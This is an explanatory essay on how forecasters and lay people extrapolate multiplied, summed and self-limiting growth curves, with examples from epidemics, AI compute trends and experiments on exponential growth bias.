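# How forecasters handle several interacting growth curves in technology, epidemics and AI

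## What changes when growth curves interact?

Forecasting one growing quantity often means forecasting several at once. The number of people in hospital during an epidemic can depend on a new virus strain spreading while an old one dies out. The computation behind an AI system depends on how much money its developer spends, how much computation a dollar buys and how well the algorithms use it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people extend a single growth curve, and have mostly found that people guess too low, a tendency called exponential growth bias. Researchers know much less about how people handle combinations of curves. The limited evidence comes from laboratory experiments, the records of epidemic and technology forecasters, and surveys that asked lay people, subject experts and practised forecasters about AI. Interpreting this evidence takes a little mathematics, because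 the right answer depends on how the curves combine.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity changes in each period. Suppose a town has 500 cases of an infection and the number rises by 9% a week. After one week the town has 545 cases and after two weeks 594, and the weekly addition keeps getting bigger because each 9% applies to a larger number. A constant growth rate gives exponential growth, or exponential decline if the rate is negative. With a starting value x₀ and a growth rate g, the quantity after t periods is

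x(t) = x₀ · (1 + g)^t

The growth factor is 1 + g, here 1.09. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or about eight weeks for this town. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Kucharski recommends dividing 72 by the weekly percentage growth rate as a shortcut, which also gives eight. So the town has 1,000 cases after 8 weeks, 2,000 after 16 and 8,000 after 32.

On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 500 to 1,000 takes up as much room as the step from 4,000 to 8,000. Exponential growth appears on it as a straight line, and the steeper the line, the higher the growth rate. A one-off multiplication shifts the line up without tilting it. This matters more than it may seem to. Kucharski's best-known example from the Covid-19 pandemic compares a pathogen that is 50% more fatal with one that is 50% more transmissible. Higher fatality multiplies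 deaths by 1.5 and leaves it there. Higher transmissibility multiplies infections by 1.5 at every round of transmission, so the excess is 2.25-fold after two rounds and about 3.4-fold after three. (Kucharski had a span of weeks in mind, and allows that the comparison could come out differently over a longer period without a vaccine.)

The same growth rate can be expressed in several ways. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation called Epoch AI that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year. It also gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

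### Factors that multiply

If an outcome is the product of three quantities, Y = A · B · C, then its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log A + log B + log C, so the slopes add on a logarithmic scale. For example, the computation a company can buy equals the dollars it spends times the computation it gets per dollar.

Some invented but not outlandish numbers show how quickly this mounts up.

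| Factor | Growth a year | Doubling time | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.5 times | 1.7 years | 7.6 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.4 times | 2.1 years | 5.4 times |
| Algorithms | 1.7 times | 1.3 years | 14.2 times |
| All three together | 3.57 times | 6.5 months | about 580 times |

A forecaster who follows spending alone expects a 7.6-fold rise, which is too low by a factor of 76. A forecaster who includes all three factors but adds them together will still be far too low. Adding the annual percentages (50, 40 and 70) gives growth of 160% a year, or 2.6 times, which compounds to only about 119 times in five years. Adding the three five-year results gives 27 times.

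Actual estimates for AI are higher. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes three annual growth rates from Epoch AI: 5-fold for training compute, 1.37-fold for hardware efficiency and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. At these rates, effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would grow 15-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.37 as well would double count better hardware, which already contributes to the growth in training compute. Forecasters who combine separate growth rates have to watch for this error.

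When growth rates multiply, an error in one of them compounds every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly twofold to sixfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 10-fold to 30-fold a year. Over five years it would grow between 100,000-fold and about 24 million-fold, so a threefold uncertainty about one factor becomes a 243-fold uncertainty about the product.

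Forecasters can also divide the growth of a product by the growth of a known factor to estimate one that nobody measured separately. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Something other than computing capacity must have contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

This is easiest when the factors are independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and attributes 88% of the gain, measured on a log scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If that is right, a developer who stopped buying more compute would also lose much of the algorithmic progress. The product formula would still hold at every moment, but a forecaster could no longer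 model a slowdown in one factor while leaving the other unchanged.

### Parts that add

Sums behave differently. If a total consists of parts that each grow at their own constant rate,

total(t) = x₁ · e^(r₁t) + x₂ · e^(r₂t) + …

When several parts each grow in proportion to e^(rt), with different values of r (the growth rate under continuous compounding), their total does not grow exponentially. The fastest-growing part makes up a growing share of the total, so the total's growth rate rises towards that part's rate. The same formula describes total infections when a new virus strain grows while an old one shrinks.

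The teaching chapter *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* presents a result by Nathan Keyfitz: if each group in a population grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of the total increases at a rate equal to the variance of the groups' growth rates, weighted by group size. The chapter's example has two countries in 1970, one of 200 million people growing at 0.75% a year and one of 50 million growing at 3.5%. Their combined population initially grows at 1.3% a year. Projecting the total at that rate for 50 years gives 478.9 million, while projecting each country separately gives 578.7 million. By then, the smaller country has nearly caught up, with 288 million people against 291 million, and the combined growth rate has reached 2.1%.

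The shortfall is about 100 million people. It arises because each country's share of the total population changed, even though neither country's growth rate did. This would probably be hard to spot early in noisy real data, because the total's growth rate rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year in the first few years.

### One process that limits another

Most growth runs into something. The standard description is logistic growth, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century:

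dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x is growing and K is a ceiling, such as the number of households that could ever buy a given appliance. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of r and the curve reaches its inflection point, after which each period adds less than the one before. Growth stops near K, which gives the curve its S shape, called a sigmoid. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its original value, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

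The ceiling can itself be a growth curve. Suppose data centres could expand at 50% a year but need electricity, and the electricity supply grows at only 10%. With those rates in the equation, data centres first grow at close to 50%, then settle at 80% of what the supply allows and grow at the same 10% rate as the supply.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, model AI capability as a product of S-curves, one for each underlying technology. They start from an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the research group that introduced the measure, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues prove that if the S-curves' inflection points are evenly spaced, their product first grows exponentially,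 then at a declining rate as one technology after another levels off, and finally flattens. Exponential growth would continue only if new technologies kept arriving.

Ge and colleagues fitted a version with two S-curves to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. One curve represents base language models, and the other represents the later training that teaches models to reason step by step. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then diverges from it. The fit is weak evidence for a plateau because Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had fitted and had more parameters to adjust than METR did. They present it as a plausible alternative, not a refutation. Two months later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) described the same METR trend as having recently accelerated. Whichever projection proves more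 accurate, the example shows that two sets of assumptions can agree closely on the past and still give different forecasts soon after.

### Growth that raises its own growth rate

Sometimes the result of growth feeds back into the rate. A simple form is

dx/dt = r · x^(1+b)

The growth rate is then r · x^b. If b is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If b is positive, growth is self-accelerating, meaning the growth rate rises with x. Doubling times then shorten, and the line bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as x rises. AI forecasters are concerned with self-accelerating growth in AI systems that do AI research, where better systems might produce still better ones faster.

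That depends on how much progress a given increase in research effort produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, under steady growth, one can calculate these returns to research from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. The growth rate of research effort is an average of the growth rates of human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research, each weighted by its share of spending. The paper found no data on the share spent on compute for those AI systems, so forecasters' arguments about feedback are partly about a number that nobody has measured.

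### Why extending a single curve works, and when it stops working

Extending a single curve means continuing the outcome's past growth, usually as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, without modelling the processes underneath. This can work well because a product of steady exponentials is itself a steady exponential. In the three-factor example, anyone who had measured growth of 3.57 times a year could forecast the 580-fold rise without knowing about the factors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the method has done reasonably well on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The method requires a stable mix of underlying processes.

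If spending stops growing after the second year while the other two factors keep growing as before, the five-year result drops from about 580 times to about 172 times. The outcome's curve is the same in both cases for the first two years, so a forecaster has to look at spending to see the slowdown coming.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work through a real version. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers devote to experiments. Writing Y for the time horizon, C for training compute and A for the algorithmic multiplier, they derive

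growth rate of Y = γ · (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Since the growth of A in turn follows the growth of experimental compute, everything on the right-hand side moves with compute. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well.

Whitfill and colleagues then put in OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which implies slower growth from about 2028. If METR's curve continued unchanged, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033, and 80% reliability would come seven years later than it would have otherwise. These dates depend on the model being right. It predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.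 Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models and found a fairly good fit with some levelling off at the top, which they do not regard as decisive. They also assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research speed up algorithmic progress without needing more hardware. With such feedback, METR's curve could underestimate progress instead of overestimating it.

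A change of mix can therefore push the error in either direction. The general problem, according to Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, is that extrapolation commonly assumes that all the forces acting on a series push it the same way, while in some series they conflict. Road deaths, for example, are the product of miles driven, which tend to rise, and deaths per mile, which tend to fall. The total can change little for years while the two trends nearly cancel, then move sharply when one of them speeds up or slows down.

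### Forecasts of the parts and forecasts of the whole

A component forecast is a forecast of one of the processes that together determine an outcome. A direct forecast is a forecast of the outcome made without first forecasting its components. A person's forecasts are coherent if their component forecasts, when combined, agree with their direct forecast. For example, if someone expects three components to grow by factors of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.7 a year for five years, their product should grow about 580-fold. If the same person directly forecasts 50-fold growth, their forecasts are incoherent by a factor of more than eleven.

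A forecaster who expects every factor and the total to stay constant is coherent, but not necessarily accurate. A mismatch between forecasts of the parts and of the total isn't always an arithmetic error either, because comparing them requires a rule for combining the parts, and the forecaster may not believe in that rule. This problem affects the main body of data on AI, which comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute with 169 forecasters in 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts participants' forecasts of hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train an economy-transforming AI. A companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the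 model's output with participants' direct forecasts of advanced AI. The two may differ because participants don't accept Cotra's rule for combining the inputs.

Many of the XPT's participants were superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from a series of tournaments on geopolitical events that the US intelligence community sponsored. After the first year, the organisers put the top 2% of participants together in elite teams, which significantly outperformed all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that the superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. If they had only been lucky, their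 accuracy would have fallen.

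## How well do people extrapolate one exponential curve?

Most people treat exponential growth as closer to linear than it is and guess too low, often by a large factor. This error is called exponential growth bias. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which students or online volunteers judged one curve without a calculator. These experiments show how much error someone might bring to each curve before combining several, but they don't test how people combine them.

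### The early experiments

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition, using both numbers and graphs. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) illustrates how hard this is with an index whose yearly values from 1971 to 1975 are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

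Wagenaar and Sagaria described people's answers with a formula that has two parameters. If the true series is

y = e^(bx)

then people continue it as if it were

y = (α · e^(βb))^x

Here b sets how fast the series grows, β is the proportion of b that a person takes into account, and α is a multiplier that stays the same however fast the series grows. Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would extrapolate perfectly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. Participants differed mainly in α.

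In the index example b is 1, so each number is about 2.7 times the one before. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would multiply by only 1.22 each year and predict about 400 for 1980, which is too low by a factor of 55. With the β for graphs, the prediction would be about 180. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that seeing more of the series does not help.

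People extrapolate better when the series is inverted so that it falls. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a fall in square miles per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht a booklet of 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Among those who predicted the value for 1980, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers. The best quarter of the students were about right, while the worst quarter did hardly better than people had done with rising series. If the index example ran downwards, from 22,026 in 1971 to 403 in 1975, a typical student would predict about 14 for 1980. The right answer is 3, so the error is a factor of five, compared with 55 for the rising version.

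Timmers and Wagenaar think falling series are easier because the answer has to lie between the last number and zero, whereas the answer to a rising series lies far outside the range of the numbers shown. In a second experiment, 27 students compared a rising and a falling curve on the same graph and said which would reach the edge first, though both always reached it at the same point. In half of the graphs the falling curve flattened out while the rising one got steeper, and in the other half this was reversed. The students chose the flattening curve 67% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that curve was rising or falling.

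Someone who extended each curve in a straight line would make the same choice, but straight lines can't explain the answers to the falling series. A line through its last two numbers, 1,097 and 403, would drop below zero within a year. The students' predictions for falling series were mostly too high, so they must have expected the decline to slow. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that people weigh both the differences between successive numbers and their ratios. Jones (1984) argues in *Perception of inflation* that people instead extrapolate with a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x², which bends upwards but eventually falls behind any exponential.

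Jones based that argument on a comparison of Canadians with Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation in the preceding years. Participants estimated a product's future price from a given inflation rate. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis were off by significantly less. Experience of fast growth seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

The earliest numbers may be unreliable. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) argues that the 1975 study by Wagenaar and Sagaria, which researchers cite more and more, has such serious design flaws that it did not show faulty reasoning by its participants at all. If Hamann is right, the values of 0.20 and 0.04 don't measure how badly people misperceive growth. The finding that people extrapolate falling number series better than rising ones would also be uncertain, because Timmers and Wagenaar compared their students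 with the 1975 results and did not test rising number series themselves. Their experiment with pairs of curves doesn't have this problem, because the same students judged steepening and flattening curves side by side. Other researchers have since found the bias with quite different tasks, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the 1975 study.

### Judging the growth of an epidemic

In one of these tasks, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students from non-technical subjects about a hypothetical outbreak in a country with 974 cases, where the number of cases grows by 26% a day. The students had to estimate how many people would have caught the disease after 30 days. The study, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, was run in March 2020, while Swiss schools and non-essential shops were closed.

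The correct answer is about 1 million. The median student given this version of the question said 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Linear growth, adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, would give about 8,600, so the median answer was far closer to linear than to exponential growth. At 9% a day, the correct answer is about 13,000, the median answer was 5,000, and 65% guessed too low. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), which uses the same data, Schonger and Sele conclude that the bias is more common when growth is faster, and most common when people judge the effect of lowering a growth rate.

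The bias also affects beliefs about real growth that has already happened. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. At the time, US cases were doubling about every three days. On average, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals. The answers also depended on what news people had seen and remembered, so this is not a clean test of extrapolation.

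### Confidence in the estimates

In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested whether people know when their estimates are poor, since those who know can look for help. They asked 96 students in California about the growth of investments, paid them up to $25 depending on accuracy, and asked what they would pay for the correct answer. Students working unaided earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered an average of $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident. Some questions involved two growing investments or a changing interest rate, so these figures don't describe single curves alone.

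In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) gave questions to 76 German business students who had studied compound interest and scored close to the maximum on a financial literacy test. On the simplest questions, such as finding the future value of one investment, the students estimated on average a 42% chance that their answer was within 10% of the truth, but only 11% of the answers were that close.

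When the same students answered the simplest questions again with a pocket calculator, 89% of the answers were within 10% of the correct value. Most of them evidently understood compound growth but couldn't do the arithmetic in their heads. We can therefore learn only a limited amount from these experiments about professional forecasters, who have computers. Forecasters who know the growth rate can calculate the rest, so they are more likely to go wrong by choosing the wrong rate or by keeping it constant for too long.

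Tools do not always help, however. The students in Levy and Tasoff's experiment did no better on its mixture of questions when they had a spreadsheet, although they were willing to pay $4.59 for one. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias still underestimated growth drastically.

### When a low forecast may be sensible

A related habit is trend damping, which means forecasting less change than the past trend implies. People forecast values below an upward trend line and above a downward one. The usual explanation is that they start from the last data point and don't adjust far enough. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, argue that people damp trends because most of the growth they encounter slows down. Populations, tumours and sales of new technologies tend to follow S-curves, so someone who sees fast growth has good reason to expect it to slow.

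Harvey and Reimers tested this explanation against the alternatives in three experiments. In the first, run online with 793 sets of responses, participants saw charts of a company's sales over 50 periods and forecast the next eight. For curves that were shallow or already flattening, they forecast more change than the trend implied. If people always adjusted too little, they would have damped these trends too.

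Another possible explanation was that people drift towards the average of the trends they have seen in the experiment. In the first experiment, some participants saw only curves that bent upwards, while others saw a mixture that included straight and flattening ones. Forecasts for a given curve clearly depended on the others in the set, which gave this explanation some support. In the third experiment, each person saw only one series, so there was no average to drift towards, but people still damped steep trends and, to a lesser degree, exaggerated shallow ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people learn from everyday life what growth is normal and pull their forecasts towards it.

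That expectation can make forecasts more accurate. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison of statistical methods on 1,001 real series, in which damping the trend improved longer-range forecasts. A later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed this result. So a forecast below the extrapolated trend may be reasonable for real series, even though it would count as an error in an experiment where the curve never slows.

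This defence fits experiments in which people see a curve and have to decide for themselves how it will continue. It fits compound interest less well, because the question fixes the rate and nothing could slow the growth. An expected slowdown also can't explain why the Americans in Lammers, Crusius and Gast's study understated growth that had already taken place. People may be applying a generally useful habit where it doesn't belong, but Harvey and Reimers did not test that. Their curves were also powers of time rather than exponentials. The steepest had an exponent of 2.25, and any growing exponential eventually outpaces such a curve.

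A forecaster who predicts 50-fold growth where the past trend implies 500-fold may therefore have failed to compound, or may believe that growth will slow. To tell which, one would have to ask what growth rate they expect as well as what result.

### What improves the estimates

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which ought to make it easier to extrapolate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of simulated outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic graphs, estimates were close to the right answer when growth averaged 31% a day. When it averaged 34%, they were better than estimates made with linear graphs.

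At 36% to 38% the advantage mostly disappeared, except over linear graphs whose vertical axis ran to 10,000, ten times the range needed for the early data. Those graphs made the outbreak look almost flat and led to the worst underestimates. The simulated growth rates also declined over the 30 days, which Hutzler and colleagues acknowledge made the task easier than steady exponential growth would have.

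A logarithmic graph can also replace underestimates with overestimates. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 students in Lithuania invented case numbers for three countries. Asked whether the Czech outbreak was more likely to grow like Spain's or like Finland's, 96% of those with a logarithmic graph answered correctly, compared with 60% of those with a linear one. But when students estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10, the linear group guessed too low and the logarithmic group too high.

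Students with the logarithmic graph were also much worse at reading the data. Only 42% correctly read the number of cases on a particular day, compared with 86% for the linear graph. Many took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when it is about 300. A short lesson reduced the difficulties with both scales. Computer science students did no better than language students before the lesson, but gained more from it.

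A simpler change is to state the doubling time instead of the growth rate. Schonger and Sele described the same outbreak to some of their students as doubling every 3 days (equivalent to 26% a day) or every 8 days (9% a day). They also asked some students for the number of cases after 30 days and others for the time until a million cases. The table shows the median answers, with the share of students who underestimated growth in brackets.

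| Question | Right answer | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Days until a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days until a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |

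For fast growth, giving the doubling time cut the median error from a factor of about 67 to about four. Part of the benefit may come from easier arithmetic, since 30 days contain exactly ten doublings of 3 days. Asking when cases would reach a million, instead of how many there would be after 30 days, helped even more. The answers to the two questions implied different growth rates. Someone who expected 15,000 cases after 30 days and steady exponential growth would expect a million cases after about 76 days, but the median answer was 30 days.

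Forecasting in short steps also raises estimates. In another experiment by Lammers and colleagues, participants learned the current number of US coronavirus cases and that it was doubling every three days. They then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher (about 2.7 times as high) than the estimates of those who answered at once. This figure doesn't measure how close either group came to the right answer. The steps matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number. A forecaster who has to work out the growth rate from noisy data would probably gain less from short steps.

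Lammers and colleagues also tried a short warning, which told participants that many people forget how growth speeds up and that cases double every three days. The warning partly corrected their estimates of recent growth. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that warnings and explanations have a mixed record.

Feedback on errors may reduce exponential growth bias more than predicting in short steps does. Banerjee and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, ran a randomised experiment in which people predicted future coronavirus cases. One group predicted in several short steps. Two others received feedback on their errors, as numbers or as graphs, and a fourth saw a range of forecasts from a statistical model. Short steps reduced the bias compared with no help, and both kinds of feedback and the forecast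 range reduced it significantly further. Such feedback is useful only when outcomes arrive soon, as daily case counts do, so it would come too late for someone forecasting decades ahead.

These remedies are hard to rank by size of effect because researchers have measured the bias in so many ways. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) is the plan for a systematic review that had found about a dozen eligible studies by February 2022. The reviewers decided not to pool the results statistically because the studies' methods and outcome measures differed too much.

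## What do experiments show when several growth rates must be combined?

Even a single exponential curve combines several growth rates, because each period's growth applies to whatever the earlier periods produced. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff define exponential growth bias as a failure to combine these rates correctly. A person in their model judges growth over one period correctly but underestimates how much the rates compound over two. The open question is whether people make a further error when they combine separate processes, beyond the one they make with each curve.

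### How one growth rate reinforces another

Suppose a quantity grows at rate i in one period and at rate j in the next. It ends up multiplied by

(1 + i)(1 + j) = 1 + i + j + ij

The term ij is growth on earlier growth, and someone who leaves it out is adding the two rates. Levy and Tasoff measure how the rates reinforce each other with a cross-partial derivative, which is how much the effect of raising one rate depends on the other. It is 1 for the true product and 0 for someone who adds the rates. Under their general definition, people are biased if the gain they expect from raising one rate becomes a smaller share of the true gain as the other rate rises.

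Their formula for the growth a person perceives over T periods is

perceived multiple = (1 + αi₁)(1 + αi₂)…(1 + αi_T) + (1 − α)(i₁ + i₂ + … + i_T)

Here α is the person's accuracy, which normally lies between 0 and 1. (It differs from the α in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula.) For two periods, the formula expands to 1 + i + j + α²ij.

If a quantity grows by 50% and then by 40%, the true multiple is 2.1. A person with α = 0 neglects compounding and expects 1.9. A person with α = 0.5 expects 1.95, because squaring α leaves only a quarter of the growth on earlier growth. These errors increase quickly over more periods. If the two rates alternate for ten periods, the true multiple is about 41, but the person with α = 0.5 expects 9.8 and the person with α = 0 expects 5.5.

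Values of α from different studies may not be comparable. *Intuition and exponential growth* presents the Levy–Tasoff model as a weighted average of exponential and linear growth. This average keeps a share α of the reinforcement between two periods, whereas the original model keeps α². At α = 0.5, the average keeps half of the reinforcement and the original model keeps a quarter.

Levy and Tasoff estimated α for 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Participants had a week to answer questions at home, could use any tools, and earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy. A typical question asked what starting value a non-growing asset would need to match a growing one after 20 periods. About a third of participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were fully accurate. The median α was between 0.5 and 0.6, so the typical person accounted for roughly a third of the extra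 growth from compounding between two periods.

The mathematics is the same when two factors grow in the same year. A forecaster who adds the annual growth rates of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency makes the same error as a person with α = 0. But Levy and Tasoff asked only about money earning interest, so their experiment doesn't show whether people are more or less prone to this error when different factors multiply. People who have learned that interest compounds may not realise that gains from cheaper hardware and better algorithms do too, or they may find this easier to see because the factors are visibly different.

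### Successive percentage changes

The simplest test gives people two percentage changes and asks for the overall result. Chen and Rao, in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, gave 255 students in Minnesota problems about fuel economy, petrol prices, investments and the value of a car. In one, a quantity rose by 30% and then by 25%. The overall rise is 62.5%, but adding the two percentages gives 55%. Across all the problems, 59% of the students chose the sum and 26% the correct answer.

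Adding percentage changes can give an answer that is too low or too high. Two falls of 30% and 25% make a total fall of 47.5%, not 55%, so people who add overestimate the decline. A rise of 40% followed by a fall of 25% leaves a gain of 5%, not 15%. In general, adding two changes a and b misses the true result by ab, so the direction of the error depends on the sign of ab. A forecaster who adds will therefore be too low when both factors grow and too high when one grows and the other shrinks.

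People seem to add percentage changes largely as a shortcut, when the correct calculation looks like too much work. In follow-up experiments with students in Miami, Chen and Rao offered some of them $2 for the right answer about two discounts, and the share who added fell from 44% to 26%. Easier numbers helped more, with 79% of students answering correctly for discounts of 50% and 20%, compared with 43% for discounts of 55% and 15%. When adding would have implied that petrol prices had fallen by 115%, only 18% of students added, compared with 50% for rises of the same size, though this comparison involved just 46 students.

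Chen and Rao's experiments test arithmetic more than beliefs about how growth processes interact. The wording made clear how the changes combined, for example by stating that the second discount applied to the already reduced price. A forecaster has to work out that rule before calculating anything. The multiple-choice answers also included the sum of the changes, which may have tempted some students.

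In another follow-up, which Chen and Rao mention only briefly, people with more numerical ability added growth rates less often, but accuracy first rose and then fell as ability increased. The suggested reason is that experts use the sum as a quick approximation. This works well for small changes, since growth of 3% followed by 2% comes to 5.06%, close to the sum of 5%, but it works poorly at the growth rates found in AI.

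Combining health risks poses a similar problem, although the risks don't have to occur in sequence. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, raises the risk of lung cancer by a roughly similar proportion in smokers and non-smokers, so the two risks approximately multiply. If smoking multiplied the risk by 20 and radon by 1.5 (round numbers, for illustration), a smoker exposed to radon would have 30 times the risk of an unexposed non-smoker. Someone who added the two increases would expect 20.5 times. The experiments on percentages make it plausible that many people would add, but don't establish it. A low answer could also come from a mistaken belief about how the two risks combine, rather than from bad arithmetic.

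### Growth rates that fluctuate

Growth rates often change from period to period, and people tend to replace them with their arithmetic average. If an asset earns 60% in odd periods and nothing in even ones, the average is 30%, but the asset grows only as much as it would at a constant 26.5%. Levy and Tasoff asked participants about an asset whose gain and loss exactly cancelled, as a 25% rise and a 20% fall do. The average of the two rates was positive, and 58% of participants thought the asset would increase in value, while 22% thought it would fall and 20% correctly answered that it would stay the same.

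The error becomes larger, and harder to notice, when the changes are random. Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, described an asset with a starting value of 100 that either rises by 70% or falls by 60% in each of twelve periods, with equal chances. The average change is a gain of 5%, so the mean final value is

100 × 1.05¹² ≈ 179.6

The median outcome has six rises and six falls, in any order, which gives

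100 × (1.7 × 0.4)⁶ ≈ 9.9

One rise and one fall together multiply the value by 0.68, so about four in five paths end below the starting value. The fifth of paths with at least eight rises contribute about 94% of the mean.

Students in Berlin had to name the most likely final value, which for these assets is the same as the median. They won €20 if at least one of 100 simulated outcomes fell within 1 of their answer. For this asset, 87% of them guessed too high, and half guessed above 120, more than twelve times the right answer. Someone who added the changes would expect 160, the starting value of 100 plus twelve average gains of 5.

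Ensthaler and colleagues tested three other assets in the same way, again starting at 100.

| Possible changes each period | Most likely final value | Answer from adding | Students who erred in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.9 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 88.6 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

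The 57% for the steadiest asset is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. For the other assets, people who ignore compounding make large errors in both directions. They are too pessimistic about strong, reliable growth and too optimistic about growth with large swings, so people do not always underestimate growth.

Practice helped only a little. Another group of students made choices about the first asset over five rounds and saw one simulated price for each asset after every round. The share who put the median too high fell from 98% in the first round to 86% in the fifth. This feedback was weak because students could learn little about a median from a single random outcome. The bias fell sharply when Ensthaler and colleagues instead worked through the possible results after two periods and pointed out the asymmetry.

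They also examined how uncertain people thought the outcome was. In one condition, a small group of 29 students in London, who had calculators, judged the final value of an asset that rose by 21.2% or fell by 18.9% in each of 140 periods. The final value had an 80% chance of being between about 1 and 746, but in every round at least 89% of the students implied a range that was too narrow. This result applies only indirectly to forecasts of several curves, because the random changes in the experiment were independent of each other, whereas an error about a lasting growth rate recurs every year.

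All these tasks require people to multiply given growth rates. This is harder than extending one steady curve, and the tasks with random rates also require some grasp of probability. But a person who neglected compounding on a single curve would make the same kind of mistake here, so the results aren't evidence of a separate difficulty with combining processes.

### Totals made of several growing parts

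Adding quantities that grow at different rates requires a different judgement from projecting a single quantity, because the fastest-growing part makes up an increasing share of the total. Levy and Tasoff give the example of $100 earning 12% and $1,000 earning 1%. Together the two accounts grow by 2% in the first period, and their combined rate then climbs towards 12%. After 30 periods they hold about $4,340. Constant growth of 2% would have produced $1,990, and a person with α = 0 would expect $1,760.

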